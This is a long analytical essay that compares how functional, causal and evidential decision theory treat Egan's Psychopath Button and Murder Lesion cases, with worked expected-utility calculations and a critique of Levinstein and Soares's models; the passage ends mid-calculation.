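# How functional decision theory handles Egan's Psychopath Button and Murder Lesion

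## Egan's two cases and the three decision theories

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as a rival to two older theories. Your decision function is the procedure that takes you from your beliefs and goals to a choice. Under FDT, you should choose the output of that function that would be best, counting everything that depends on that output. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on your doing it. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause.

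The three theories agree in most everyday choices, but they can diverge when an act correlates with some good or bad feature of the world without causing it. Philosophers compare the theories largely by inventing small cases of this kind and asking which act seems rational. Andy Egan, a philosopher then at the Australian National University, devised two of the most discussed, Psychopath Button and Murder Lesion. In both, CDT appears to recommend an act even though choosing it is strong evidence that it will turn out badly. *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (Egan 2005) presents both cases. It is a draft of the paper that the *Philosophical Review* published in 2007, ten years before Yudkowsky and Soares presented FDT.

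### Why causal decision theory looked right

Egan begins with the kind of example that converted him to CDT. In the Smoking Lesion, Susan is deciding whether to smoke. In her world, smoking is correlated with lung cancer, but only because a single underlying condition tends to cause both. Among people with the condition, and among people without it, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers. Susan would rather smoke than not, whether or not she gets cancer. Egan thinks she clearly should smoke.

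EDT gives the opposite advice. It scores an act a as follows:

EDT: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, u(a, s) is how good the agent thinks it would be to do a in state s, and P(s | a) is her probability for s given that she does a. Susan's probability of cancer is much higher given that she smokes than given that she refrains, so refraining scores better. Yet refraining would not protect her. The philosopher David Lewis called refraining for this reason an irrational policy of "managing the news".

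CDT replaces the conditional probability with the result of an intervention:

CDT: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(Act = a)) · u(a, s)

The "do" notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It presupposes a dependence graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables would change if you changed another. Intervening means setting one variable by hand and updating only the variables downstream of it. In Susan's graph, arrows run from the underlying condition to both smoking and cancer, but none runs from smoking to cancer. Setting her act to "smoke" therefore leaves the probability of cancer unchanged, so she may as well smoke and enjoy it.

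Egan states CDT without graphs. His agent weighs outcomes by her unconditional probabilities for "dependency hypotheses", Lewis's term for complete descriptions of how the things she cares about depend causally on what she does. In the cases below, this version is equivalent to the graph-based one because in both, the agent scores every option using the same probability for any state that her act does not affect.

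### Psychopath Button and Murder Lesion

In Psychopath Button, Paul is deciding whether to press a button that would kill all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be much better without them. But he is "quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button", and he would much rather live in a world with psychopaths than die.

In Murder Lesion, Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. Things will go very well for her if she shoots and hits, but very badly if she shoots and misses, because Alfred always finds out about failed attempts on his life. If she does not shoot, her life stays tolerable. Mary thinks she would very likely hit if she shot, because she has been practising, her gun is accurate, and Alfred is large and slow. She also knows of a brain lesion that makes people more likely to attempt murder and tends to spoil their aim. Most people who shoot have the lesion, so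 most people who shoot miss. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) quotes the published wording, which differs slightly from the draft. In the published version, Alfred is Mary's rival, training does not help anyone with the lesion, and Mary starts out fairly confident that she will not shoot.

Egan values Mary's outcomes at 10 for a hit, −10 for a miss and 0 for not shooting. He specifies only whether her probabilities are above or below one half, so suppose she is 80 percent confident that if she were to shoot, she would hit. Suppose also that this figure falls to 20 percent conditional on her shooting, since shooting would be a sign of the lesion. The two figures are consistent if she initially doubts that she will shoot. Under CDT she uses the 80 percent figure, because shooting would not give her the lesion. Shooting then scores 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, which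 is better than the 0 for not shooting. Under EDT she uses the 20 percent figure, and shooting scores −6.

The same reasoning applies to Paul. Pressing the button would not make him a psychopath, because he either already is one or isn't. CDT therefore uses the same probability that he is a psychopath for both options. If that probability is low enough, CDT recommends pressing, since he would probably rid the world of psychopaths and survive. Egan leaves Paul's low starting probability implicit, but Dohrn makes it explicit in *Egan and Agents*, a defence of a modified EDT. The objection needs this assumption because if Paul already strongly suspected that he was a psychopath, CDT too would recommend not pressing.

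Once Paul supposes that he will press, he has strong evidence that he is a psychopath and that the button will kill him. Egan objects that CDT gives this evidence no weight. He holds that, between two options, it is irrational to take the one you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome, though he allows that a large enough prize can justify a gamble that will probably fail. Given his payoffs, Mary should not shoot and Paul should not press. CDT recommends both acts, so Egan concludes that it is false. CDT handles Susan's case because it does not treat an act as evidence about the act's own background, and that same feature leads to the wrong answer here. Egan says he has no alternative theory to offer.

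Egan's argument rests on intuition, which is firmer about the button than about the lesion. According to Egan, nearly everyone he asked found pressing irrational, but some people did not find shooting irrational. He thinks both cases succeed, though he needs only one. Dohrn reports that informal polls of philosophers with no training in decision theory strongly supported Egan about the button. Neither gives figures, so this is weak evidence of what most people think, though I know of no reason to expect a careful survey to reverse the result for the button.

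Defenders of CDT answer that Egan has misapplied it. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2012) uses a version of Murder Lesion with exact frequencies to argue that Egan makes agents commit themselves before they have used all the information available to them. As Armendt puts it, CDT works with the agent's current beliefs, while Egan holds her to her initial ones. When Mary notices that she is inclined to shoot, she should raise her probability of having the lesion, and CDT then recommends holding fire. But once she expects to hold fire, she has reason to think that she lacks the lesion, and shooting looks good again. Philosophers call this decision instability, where growing confident that you will do an act makes that act look worse than its alternative. Joyce's remedy is deliberational CDT, in which the agent keeps updating on her own evaluations until her beliefs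 about what she will do settle. At that point Mary regards shooting and refraining as equally good, whereas Egan judges shooting irrational.

### How functional decision theory differs

FDT keeps the machinery of CDT and moves the point of intervention. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the paper in which Levinstein and Soares apply FDT to Egan's cases, the formula is:

FDT: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) · u(a, s)

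The variable FDT(P, G) stands for the output of the agent's decision function, given her probabilities P and her dependence graph G. Levinstein and Soares summarize FDT's approach with the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." An agent following FDT asks what would change if her deliberation reached a different conclusion, whereas an agent following CDT asks what would change if her body did something different.

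The two interventions give different results only if something besides the act depends on the decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence. Something subjunctively depends on your decision function if it would differ had the function given a different output, whether or not your act causes it. They give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if the sum were different, both displays would be different. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case, as when a scribe copies down whatever a calculator shows. A coincidental match is not subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the one in Tokyo.

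Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows the difference. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if the predictor expected the agent to take that box alone.

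Under CDT, the opaque box's contents are fixed. Whatever the probability that it contains the million, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so the agent takes both. Under FDT, the prediction varies with the output of the agent's decision function, because the predictor reached it by accurately modelling how the agent decides. Setting the output to "one box" makes the opaque box 99 percent likely to be full, for an expected $990,000. Setting it to "two boxes" makes the opaque box 99 percent likely to be empty, for an expected $11,000, so the agent takes one box. She thinks it is a mistake to imagine her decision changing while an accurate model of it stays the same, but she does not think her choice sends a signal back in time.

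EDT also recommends one box, so Newcomb's problem alone does not separate it from FDT. A good predictive record does not by itself establish subjunctive dependence. Levinstein and Soares show this with a variant in which 99 percent of blue-eyed people take both boxes. The agent has blue eyes and knows that the predictor looks only at eye colour. The predictor could be right about blue-eyed people 99 times in 100, but its prediction does not depend on the agent's deliberation, so deciding differently would not change what is in the box. An FDT agent therefore ignores the correlation between eye colour and choice and takes both boxes.

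### What the 2017 paper covers

Yudkowsky and Soares work through nine numbered dilemmas, including Newcomb's problem, the Smoking Lesion and Death in Damascus, in which a man tries to flee Death, who has foreseen where he will go. They discuss neither Psychopath Button nor Murder Lesion. They cite Egan once in the text, alongside Allan Gibbard and William Harper, for the claim that CDT does better than EDT in the Smoking Lesion.

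FDT agrees with CDT about the smoking lesion. In their version, the lesion makes people love smoking and gives them a 99 percent chance of fatal cancer, compared with 1 percent for everyone else. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. Unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, the lesion doesn't model the agent's reasoning. The FDT agent's graph has an arrow from her decision function to her act, but none from the function to the cancer.

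Because the lesion works by changing what people like, Yudkowsky and Soares complete the calculation by assuming that the agent has one of two sets of preferences, each with its own decision function, and doesn't know which. When she considers what the smoke-loving function should output, her choice makes a difference only if that function controls her. This has probability p, her probability of having the lesion. Her chance of cancer is the same whether or not she smokes, so the expected value of smoking is p × $1,000 higher than that of not smoking.

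The Smoking Lesion is a weak precedent for Murder Lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "badly confused", partly because it requires an agent who does not know her own desires, and they recommend that philosophers abandon it. The payoffs also differ, since smoking is better than refraining whether or not the agent has the lesion, but shooting is better than refraining only if Mary does not have hers. So even if Mary's lesion is as independent of her decision function as the smoker's is, she needs to know how likely she is to have it.

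Before doing that arithmetic, someone applying FDT has to draw the graph, and Yudkowsky and Soares offer no general method for working out which arrows belong in it. Egan's description of Paul does not settle this either. Egan says that only a psychopath would press the button. That could be true because being a psychopath partly consists in being someone who would decide to press, which would make Paul's psychopathy more like the prediction in Newcomb's problem. It could equally be true because psychopathy pushes people towards the button, much as the smoker's lesion pushes people towards cigarettes.

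## Psychopath Button: the case for refraining and the readings that favour pressing

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares acknowledge several ways to model Egan's button case under FDT. They choose the one they find "most natural and illustrative", on which being a psychopath is a matter of how you would act in various real or hypothetical circumstances. On this dispositional reading, your decision function determines how you would act, and therefore whether you are a psychopath, and the FDT agent never presses. A footnote allows for a fixed-trait reading, on which psychopathy does not depend on your decision function's output. On that reading, FDT can recommend pressing.

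Levinstein and Soares assign no utilities in this case, so the following figures are only illustrative. Suppose that dying is worth −100 to the agent, surviving in a world without psychopaths is worth +10, and the status quo is worth 0. If p is the probability that she is a psychopath, supposing that her decision function outputs "press", then:

Value of pressing = −100p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 110p

Pressing has positive expected utility only if p is below 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. Refraining scores 0 whether or not she is a psychopath, because nobody dies if she doesn't press. The two readings differ only in the value of p.

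### Refraining on the dispositional reading

Levinstein and Soares call their FDT agent Fiona. In her dependence graph, arrows run from her decision function to her act and to whether she is a psychopath. If the function outputs "press", she is the kind of person who would press a button that kills so many people. That makes her a psychopath, so she dies. If it outputs "don't press", everyone lives. Egan says only that Paul is "quite confident" that pressers are psychopaths. If that confidence is 95 percent, pressing is worth 0.95 × −100 + 0.05 × 10 = −94.5, and Fiona refrains.

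She does not have to assume that refraining would make her a non-psychopath. Some psychopaths presumably leave the button alone, and she may be one of them, but her payoff from refraining is the same either way.

Levinstein and Soares grant that everyone is born either a psychopath or not, and that nothing Fiona does can causally change which she is. They argue that a condition she has had since birth can still depend on her decision today, if the condition consists in being disposed to decide that way. The calculators from the 2017 paper illustrate this. A working calculator made ten years ago has always been disposed to show 7,336 if someone enters 6288 + 1048. If the sum were different, a working calculator would have left the factory with a different disposition. Entering the sum today doesn't causally change that disposition. Similarly, Fiona may always have been someone who would refrain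 in this situation, but only because her decision function outputs "don't press" in this situation. Levinstein and Soares say the same of predictions, which can depend on your decision even if the predictor made them before you were born.

This argument works only if the inborn condition is, at least in part, a fact about how she would decide. If "psychopath" instead names a brain abnormality that tends to produce ruthless decisions, she could have it whatever her decision function outputs, and the argument would not apply.

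Levinstein and Soares describe psychopaths as people who "tend to act (or would act)" in certain ways, but pressing this button is only one act. Someone might press it after a careful calculation and behave decently for the rest of her life. Whether she counts as a psychopath then depends on how much this one disposition matters. The argument for refraining can still hold if pressing is only fairly loosely connected to being a psychopath. With the payoffs above, Fiona should refrain as long as outputting "press" would put her chance of being a psychopath above 1 in 11.

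On the dispositional reading, anyone who would press in Fiona's situation is a psychopath. Levinstein and Soares hold that different instances of one decision function always give matching outputs, so if Fiona supposes that she presses, she should also suppose that everyone else who shares her decision function is a psychopath and that the button kills them too. If she cares about them, she has another reason to refrain, which Levinstein and Soares do not discuss.

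### How the causal agent differs

Levinstein and Soares's CDT agent, Carl, treats psychopathy as a feature of his environment that influences what he does. They think, contrary to Egan, that deliberational CDT gets this case close to right. Carl faces the same instability as Mary in Murder Lesion. He ends up very likely to refrain, though he may still toss a heavily biased coin and press if it lands the wrong way.

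In *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz assigns −90 to pressing as a psychopath, +10 to pressing as a non-psychopath and 0 to doing nothing. He concludes that a CDT agent should be 90 percent inclined to do nothing and 10 percent inclined to press. She is then 10 percent confident that she is a psychopath, so the expected value of pressing is 0.1 × −90 + 0.9 × 10 = 0, the same as doing nothing. With a payoff of −100 for dying, the chance of pressing falls slightly, to 1 in 11. If all pressers really are psychopaths, an agent who presses with that probability loses about 9 units on average, while Fiona, the FDT agent, loses nothing because she doesn't press.

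Fiona also does not need to search for an equilibrium, because her 95 percent figure describes how things would be if her function output "press", and it stays the same however likely she thinks that output is. Levinstein and Soares count this in FDT's favour. Fiona refrains because she would be a psychopath if she pressed, which is close to the reason an ordinary person would give.

Schwarz is replying to the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who argues in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* that CDT is committed to pressing. Ahmed compares Egan's button, A, with a button B that also kills all psychopaths. Pressing B costs a small fee but is no sign of psychopathy. Someone confident that she is not a psychopath should prefer pressing B to doing nothing. If she has to choose between A and B, then under CDT she should press A, because that saves the fee whether or not she is a psychopath. Ahmed concludes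 that pressing A must also be better than doing nothing.

Schwarz denies that A has the same value in both choices. When the only options are A and B, a CDT agent expects to press A, so she becomes confident that she is a psychopath and values A at −90. When the alternative is doing nothing, she stays undecided and values A at 0. On this view, the value an agent assigns to an option can depend on the alternatives, because they affect what she expects to do.

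Schwarz does not apply FDT to these choices, but FDT's verdicts follow from the two graphs. On the dispositional reading, outputting "press A" would make the agent a psychopath, but outputting "press B" would not. She therefore prefers B to doing nothing, and doing nothing to A. With all three options available she presses B, whereas Schwarz's CDT agent is 90 percent inclined to do nothing and 10 percent inclined to press A. On the fixed-trait reading, if the chance of being a psychopath is low enough, the FDT agent prefers A to B and B to doing nothing. On either reading her ranking is the same in all three choices, so FDT doesn't need Schwarz's reply. But the choice between the buttons is rather artificial because, as Schwarz points out, it is hard to see why unwillingness to pay a small fee would be a sign of psychopathy.

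Schwarz also notes that choosing between A and B has the form of Newcomb's problem. *Smokers and psychos*, a defence of CDT, mainly argues that if CDT is right about Newcomb's problem, it is right about Egan's cases. A supporter of FDT can accept this conditional without conceding that CDT is right about Egan's cases, since she thinks CDT is wrong about Newcomb's problem.

### Pressing on the fixed-trait reading

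*Cheating Death in Damascus* says in a footnote that its model of Murder Lesion is in effect another way to model the button. On that model, psychopathy "routes around your reasoning process to (partially) control your actions directly", so a psychopath's hand might move to the button whatever she had concluded about it. Psychopaths would therefore press more often than other people, and most pressers would be psychopaths, even though nobody's psychopathy depended on the output of her decision function.

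On this reading, an FDT agent's chance of being a psychopath does not change when she considers outputting "press". If that chance is 5 percent, pressing is worth 0.05 × −100 + 0.95 × 10 = +4.5, and she should press. Levinstein and Soares do not state this verdict, but their alternative model implies it for anyone whose chance of being a psychopath is low enough.

The break-even chance depends on how bad dying is, and Egan says that Paul "very strongly" prefers living alongside psychopaths to dying. If dying is worth −1,000 instead of −100, the break-even chance falls to 1 in 101. Pressing at a 5 percent chance is then worth −40.5, so FDT recommends refraining on the fixed-trait reading as well.

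Paul can have a 5 percent chance of being a psychopath even though 95 percent of pressers are psychopaths. Suppose that 10,000 people get the chance to press, and 500 of them are psychopaths. If 190 of the psychopaths and 10 of the others press, then 95 percent of the 200 pressers are psychopaths, although most psychopaths do not press.

These figures hold only if hardly anyone reasons as the FDT agent does. If all 10,000 people followed FDT, accepted the fixed-trait reading and acted on their conclusions, all of them would press. Only 5 percent of pressers would then be psychopaths, so it would be false that only a psychopath would press. On the fixed-trait reading, then, Paul's belief has to be a generalisation about how other people come to press, with Paul as a possible exception. Egan's wording fits this poorly. Paul is confident that only a psychopath *would* press such a button, which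 most naturally includes Paul himself, even if he presses after thinking it through. On the dispositional reading, his belief can include him. I think this makes the dispositional reading the better interpretation of Egan's text, though it doesn't show that real psychopathy works that way.

### What links the trait to the act

Participants in an online forum thread disagreed about how FDT would handle the button. One position was that FDT plainly refrains. If FDT outputs "press", all psychopaths die, including the presser by the terms of the problem. If it outputs "don't press", nobody dies. On this view, Paul's belief about pressers may be wrong, but a decision theory can't be expected to protect people from mistaken beliefs about the world.

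This argument reaches Fiona's answer without her account of psychopathy, but it skips a step. An FDT agent does not act on every reliable correlation, as the blue-eyed variant of Newcomb's problem showed. To refrain for Fiona's reason, the agent has to believe that her psychopathy depends on her decision function. Being told that pressers are psychopaths is enough only if she takes it to mean that she would be a psychopath if she decided to press.

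Another participant replied that the answer depends on how psychopathy is linked to pressing. If psychopathy damages the ability to reason, asking what Paul should conclude may make little sense, since he may be unable to reach the right conclusion. If the link is different, pressing as a result of sound reasoning may not be correlated with psychopathy at all, even though pressing in general is. This is close to the fixed-trait reading.

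The same participant observed that in everyday speech, "only a psychopath would press" suggests that psychopaths have different values, particularly that they mind killing less. This possibility falls between the two readings, because psychopathy would be a fixed trait but Paul could learn something about it before deciding, by noticing what he wants. Someone in a separate discussion proposed testing this by imagining a safe button that kills every psychopath except the person who presses it. If Paul is sure he would press the safe button, he has strong evidence that he is a psychopath. If that evidence raises the probability that he is one above 1 in 11, he should refrain under FDT, even though his psychopathy does not depend on his decision. The test is useless if nearly everyone would like psychopaths dead and only psychopaths would act on the wish, because Paul's wanting them dead would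 then be almost no evidence that he is one.

A more sceptical position was that the case is too vague to have an answer. Egan does not say whether the button works by an ordinary definition of psychopathy or by one that counts anyone who would press, and if the latter, whether it also kills people who never had the chance. Another participant assumed a 2 percent chance of being a psychopath, with dying 100 times as bad as a world without psychopaths would be good. Pressing then scores about −1, which the participant thought was so close to zero that Paul lacked the information to decide, whatever his decision theory. The case is vague, but most of the vagueness concerns the dependence graph. A figure of 2 percent is appropriate only if pressing would leave Paul's chance of being a psychopath almost unchanged. On the dispositional reading, that chance is close to 1, and no reasonable adjustment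 of the payoffs would make pressing worthwhile.

The argument for pressing is clearest in one participant's variant, which has many islands. Each island has a button that kills only the psychopaths there. Paul has records showing that only psychopaths have pressed the buttons before. He may think that his decision would come from a different source than theirs, in which case the records are little evidence about him. The participant suggested, half in jest, that an EDT agent would refrain, a CDT agent would press for psychopathic reasons and die, and an FDT agent would press for non-psychopathic reasons and do best.

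The fixed-trait reading needs a correlation drawn from other people and a reason for Paul to think it doesn't extend to him, and the variant makes both explicit. Paul could still die if he presses. If 5 percent of FDT agents are psychopaths for reasons unconnected with their decisions, 5 percent of those who press will die, and the average payoff is still +4.5. Paul also has to be right about where his decision comes from, and a psychopath could easily persuade himself that he was pressing for purely decision-theoretic reasons.

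## The argument that FDT should shoot in Murder Lesion

Levinstein and Soares conclude that an FDT agent should shoot, on one way of filling in the details of the case. They treat the lesion much as their footnote treats psychopathy on the fixed-trait reading, as a condition that can control what the agent does without going through her reasoning. Egan describes the odds only loosely, so they use the version Joyce discussed in 2012, which has exact frequencies.

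In this version Alfred is a despot, and the agent cares only about whether shooting him would make her fellow citizens better off. She is a random member of a population in which 20 percent of people have a brain lesion that makes them bolder but also makes their hands tremble. Eighty percent of people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss, while 10 percent of people without it shoot, and they always hit. A miss is worth −30, a hit +10, and not shooting 0.

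Out of 1,000 people, 200 have the lesion, and 160 of those shoot and miss. Of the other 800, 80 shoot and hit. Two thirds of the 240 shooters therefore have the lesion, and this is the proportion that matters under EDT:

EDT: U(shoot) = 2/3 × −30 + 1/3 × 10 ≈ −16.7

Under CDT, an agent who has only just started deliberating uses the 20 percent figure for the whole population:

CDT: U(shoot) = 0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10 = +2

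EDT therefore recommends refraining, and CDT initially recommends shooting. CDT rates shooting and refraining equally when the chance that she has the lesion is 25 percent. She starts at 20 percent, so slight evidence that she has the lesion would reverse CDT's recommendation.

### Where a CDT agent's deliberation ends

In a talk that uses different numbers, *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) denies that CDT requires the agent to act on her initial evaluation. On his view, she should act on an evaluation only if it takes into account all the available evidence about what her act would cause, including evidence from her own deliberation. The evaluation must also be compatible with her being confident that she will do whatever she rates highest.

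The value of +2 meets neither condition. Its calculation uses only a 24 percent chance that she shoots, although she rates shooting higher than refraining, and leaves out that preference as possible evidence about whether she has the lesion.

The 2012 frequencies show the size of the resulting instability. If she were sure she would shoot, her chance of having the lesion would be two thirds, and shooting would be worth −16.7. If she were sure she would refrain, her chance would be 1 in 19, and shooting would be worth about +7.9. Her deliberation settles only when she puts her chance of having the lesion at 25 percent, because shooting and refraining are then both worth 0.

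Armendt defends CDT with fewer assumptions in what he calls the Simple Response. He thinks Egan's intuition that shooting is irrational comes from following Mary's deliberation for one step and then stopping for no good reason, when one more step would make shooting look better again.

Unlike Joyce, Armendt does not require Mary to reach equilibrium before she acts. Deliberation takes time, and she may reasonably stop and act on the beliefs she has. If she does reach equilibrium, she faces a tie and can pick either option. This answers the charge that CDT recommends an act she expects to turn out badly, but CDT then does not rule out shooting, and Egan thinks a correct theory should.

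### How often a CDT agent shoots

In both the 2017 version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* and a later revision, Levinstein and Soares say that CDT agents will shoot with 25 percent probability "no matter how strong the correlation" between shooting and shaky hands. This is mistaken. At equilibrium, 25 percent is the agent's chance of having the lesion. Her chance of shooting also depends on how strongly shooting indicates the lesion.

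Suppose that her chance of having the lesion stays at 2/3 given that she shoots and 1/19 given that she refrains. If p is her chance of shooting, equilibrium requires:

(2/3)p + (1/19)(1 − p) = 0.25

The solution is p = 9/28, or about 32 percent. If the correlation were perfect, so that everyone who shot had the lesion and no one else did, her chance of shooting would be 25 percent. She would miss every time she shot, for an expected payoff of 0.25 × −30 = −7.5, the figure Levinstein and Soares give. With the frequencies in their own example, her expected payoff is about −5.4.

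Joyce uses the term "free updating" for keeping those two conditional probabilities fixed. The agent treats her growing inclination to shoot as something she has learned about herself, and allows that she may be more likely to shoot than the statistics suggest, whether or not she has the lesion. Under constrained updating, she instead holds fixed the rates at which people with and without the lesion shoot. Her equilibrium chance of shooting is then 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 27.5 percent.

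The difference is larger in the talk's example, where 30 percent of people have the lesion, 70 percent of those shoot, and hits and misses are worth +10 and −10. The agent ends up with a 60 percent chance of shooting under free updating and 40 percent under constrained updating. Joyce thinks constrained updating fits Murder Lesion better, but says he has no principled argument against free updating.

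Correcting the figure doesn't answer Levinstein and Soares's objection that CDT agents do predictably worse than people who never shoot. On either kind of updating, an agent who shoots with her equilibrium probability loses more than 5 units on average. A defender of CDT can reply that the agent need not shoot with that probability. For Joyce, the equilibrium probabilities measure how strongly she is motivated towards each act, and she may rationally do either, so she can refrain and lose nothing.

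However, the equilibrium is hard to reconcile with the description of the population. If all 1,000 people reasoned this way, each would conclude that she had a 25 percent chance of having the lesion, but only 200 would have it. An inclination to shoot is evidence of the lesion only if people with the lesion are more likely to have that inclination. If everyone reaches it by the same calculation, it isn't evidence of who has the lesion. The argument for shooting under FDT relies on a similar point.

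### Why the lesion cannot change the function's output

The obvious way to apply FDT would be to take CDT's graph, in which an arrow runs from the lesion to the act, and replace the act with the decision function. FDT would then give the same answer as CDT. Levinstein and Soares admit that this would cast doubt on their claim that CDT goes wrong by ignoring subjunctive dependence.

Levinstein and Soares reject this graph because the decision function is deterministic, so its inputs (probabilities, utilities and a dependence graph) fix its output. A lesion can stop someone from doing what FDT recommends, but it can't change what FDT recommends for a given set of inputs, just as a fault in a calculator can make it display the wrong sum without changing what the sum is. A lesion might change the inputs, as it does in the Smoking Lesion by altering what people like, but Levinstein and Soares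 do not model Murder Lesion that way.

The lesion must still make people more likely to shoot, since that is part of the case. If it can't do so by changing FDT's output, something other than that output must sometimes determine the act. Joyce does not say how the lesion and the decision function combine. This does not matter to a CDT agent, who intervenes on her act, but an FDT agent needs to know when her function's output controls what she does.

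### A model in which FDT shoots

Levinstein and Soares fill the gap with a model they describe as one of many possibilities. Everyone is born with one of two algorithms. With probability y, the first makes its owner shoot automatically, whatever FDT recommends, and the second makes its owner refrain automatically. With probability 1 − y, both follow FDT.

A person with the lesion has the shooting algorithm with probability x and the refraining algorithm with probability 1 − x. For a person without the lesion, these probabilities are reversed. x is how closely the wiring matches the lesion, and y is how often the wiring overrides FDT.

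Levinstein and Soares leave both parameters open. If y is 0.9 and x is 8/9, for example, 1,000 people divide up as follows:

| What determines the act | With the lesion | Without the lesion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wiring makes them shoot | 160 | 80 |
| Wiring makes them refrain | 20 | 640 |
| They follow FDT | 20 | 80 |

FDT's output affects only the 100 people in the bottom row, because the other 900 do the same thing whatever it recommends. If FDT recommends refraining, the 100 score 0. If it recommends shooting, 20 of them miss and 80 hit, for a total of −600 + 800 = +200. Shooting therefore raises the average payoff across all 1,000 people by 0.2.

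For any y, the value that outputting "shoot" adds is:

(1 − y)(0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10) = 2 − 2y

This is positive whenever FDT has any chance of controlling the act, so FDT shoots. The result does not depend on x, so FDT would shoot even if the wiring matched the lesion perfectly.

The result depends on how common the lesion is among people who follow FDT. In the model, FDT followers make up the same share, 1 − y, of people with the lesion as of people without it. The lesion is therefore as common among them as in the whole population, at 20 percent, which is below the break-even point of 25 percent. Levinstein and Soares think FDT is right to ignore the correlation between shooting and the lesion, because the correlation disappears among the people whose acts FDT controls.

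Yudkowsky and Soares use similar reasoning in a simpler dilemma, the Cosmic Ray Problem. An agent chooses between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she will need a $1,000 hospital check-up. If an EDT agent almost always takes the $1, she takes the $100 only when a ray has hit her. She therefore sees taking the $100 as a sign that she needs the check-up, and takes the $1. An FDT agent takes the $100, because deciding to take it would not make a ray hit her.

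The lesion model has the same structure. If everyone who follows FDT refrains, the only people who shoot are those whose wiring makes them do it. With the numbers in the table, two thirds of these shooters have the lesion. An EDT agent who can't tell whether she is in control treats this as a reason not to shoot. An FDT agent considers what would happen if the people who follow FDT shot, and only one in five of those people has the lesion.

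This comparison makes shooting seem reasonable within the model, but it supports shooting less strongly in Egan's or Joyce's original case. The Cosmic Ray Problem already includes the assumption that the ray strikes regardless of what the agent decides, whereas Levinstein and Soares had to add the corresponding assumption to Murder Lesion.

Their verdict also fits poorly with how FDT's supporters have used the case against CDT. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, announced *Cheating Death in Damascus* in *New paper* (2017). The announcement lists Murder Lesion among dilemmas in which CDT fails and EDT succeeds. But EDT refrains in Murder Lesion, so it succeeds only if refraining is right. In that case, FDT gets the case wrong on Levinstein and Soares's model, and does so more consistently than a CDT agent who shoots about a third of the time.

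### Whether the model fits Joyce's frequencies

Levinstein and Soares do not check whether their model can reproduce the frequencies in the case, so this calculation is not theirs. The numbers in the table match those frequencies exactly if the people who follow FDT refrain. Then 160 of the 200 people with the lesion shoot (80 percent), as do 80 of the 800 without it (10 percent). But FDT recommends shooting in the model, and if its followers shoot, the rates rise to 90 percent and 20 percent.

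Other values of x and y do not solve the problem. If FDT outputs "shoot", matching Joyce's frequencies requires:

With the lesion: xy + (1 − y) = 0.8

Without the lesion: (1 − x)y + (1 − y) = 0.1

Adding the two equations gives 2 − y = 0.9, so y would have to be 1.1, which is impossible for a probability. If FDT outputs "refrain", the equations become xy = 0.8 and (1 − x)y = 0.1, and the solution is y = 0.9 and x = 8/9, the values in the table.

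Joyce's frequencies therefore can't describe a population of FDT agents in this model. They could describe people who refrain whenever they are in control. An FDT agent could be an exception among them, as Paul is on the fixed-trait reading of Psychopath Button.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar complaint about the Smoking Lesion on behalf of EDT. They say the EDT agent's probability distribution "lies to her". If everyone in her population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. The statistics can be accurate only if the other people use a different decision procedure and she doesn't know it. They conclude that one can fairly say the problem mistreats EDT.

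An FDT agent in Murder Lesion could make the same complaint, but the misleading statistics affect her decision less. The EDT agent refrains from smoking because of the correlation, so her decision depends on the part of the description that would be false in a population of agents like her. The FDT agent uses the payoffs, the 20 percent base rate and the assumption that the lesion does not affect her chance of being in control, but not the rates of 80 percent and 10 percent.

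EDT agents have less reason to object to the frequencies in this model than in the Smoking Lesion. If they can't tell whether they are in control, they refrain, and a population of them could produce Joyce's frequencies exactly. If they could tell, those in control would put their chance of having the lesion at 20 percent, value shooting at +2, and shoot, so the frequencies would be wrong for them too.

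One easy repair is to change the shooting rates to 90 percent for people with the lesion and 20 percent for people without it. A population of FDT agents with y = 0.9 and x = 8/9 would match these figures. Out of 1,000 people, 340 would shoot, and 180 of those, or 53 percent, would have the lesion and miss. EDT would value shooting at about −11.2 and recommend refraining. FDT would still recommend shooting, and the average payoff across the population would be −3.8, compared with −4 if the people who follow FDT refrained.

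## Whether the verdicts come from the theory or from the assumed structure

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares say that other ways of specifying Murder Lesion can produce different problems with different correct answers, and that none they know of creates a difficulty for FDT, but they don't work through any. Joyce's wording suggests one alternative, and Yudkowsky and Soares's treatment of the Smoking Lesion suggests another. Neither FDT paper applies these alternatives to Murder Lesion, so the calculations below are not theirs.

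### A lesion that supplies the nerve to shoot

In Joyce's version, not everyone has the nerve to pull the trigger, and eight in ten people with the lesion "can bring themselves to shoot". This suggests that the lesion acts after the decision, by helping people carry it out. Suppose that a decision to shoot leads to a shot 80 percent of the time in people with the lesion and 10 percent of the time in everyone else. Outputting "shoot" is then worth:

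0.2 × 0.8 × −30 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = −4

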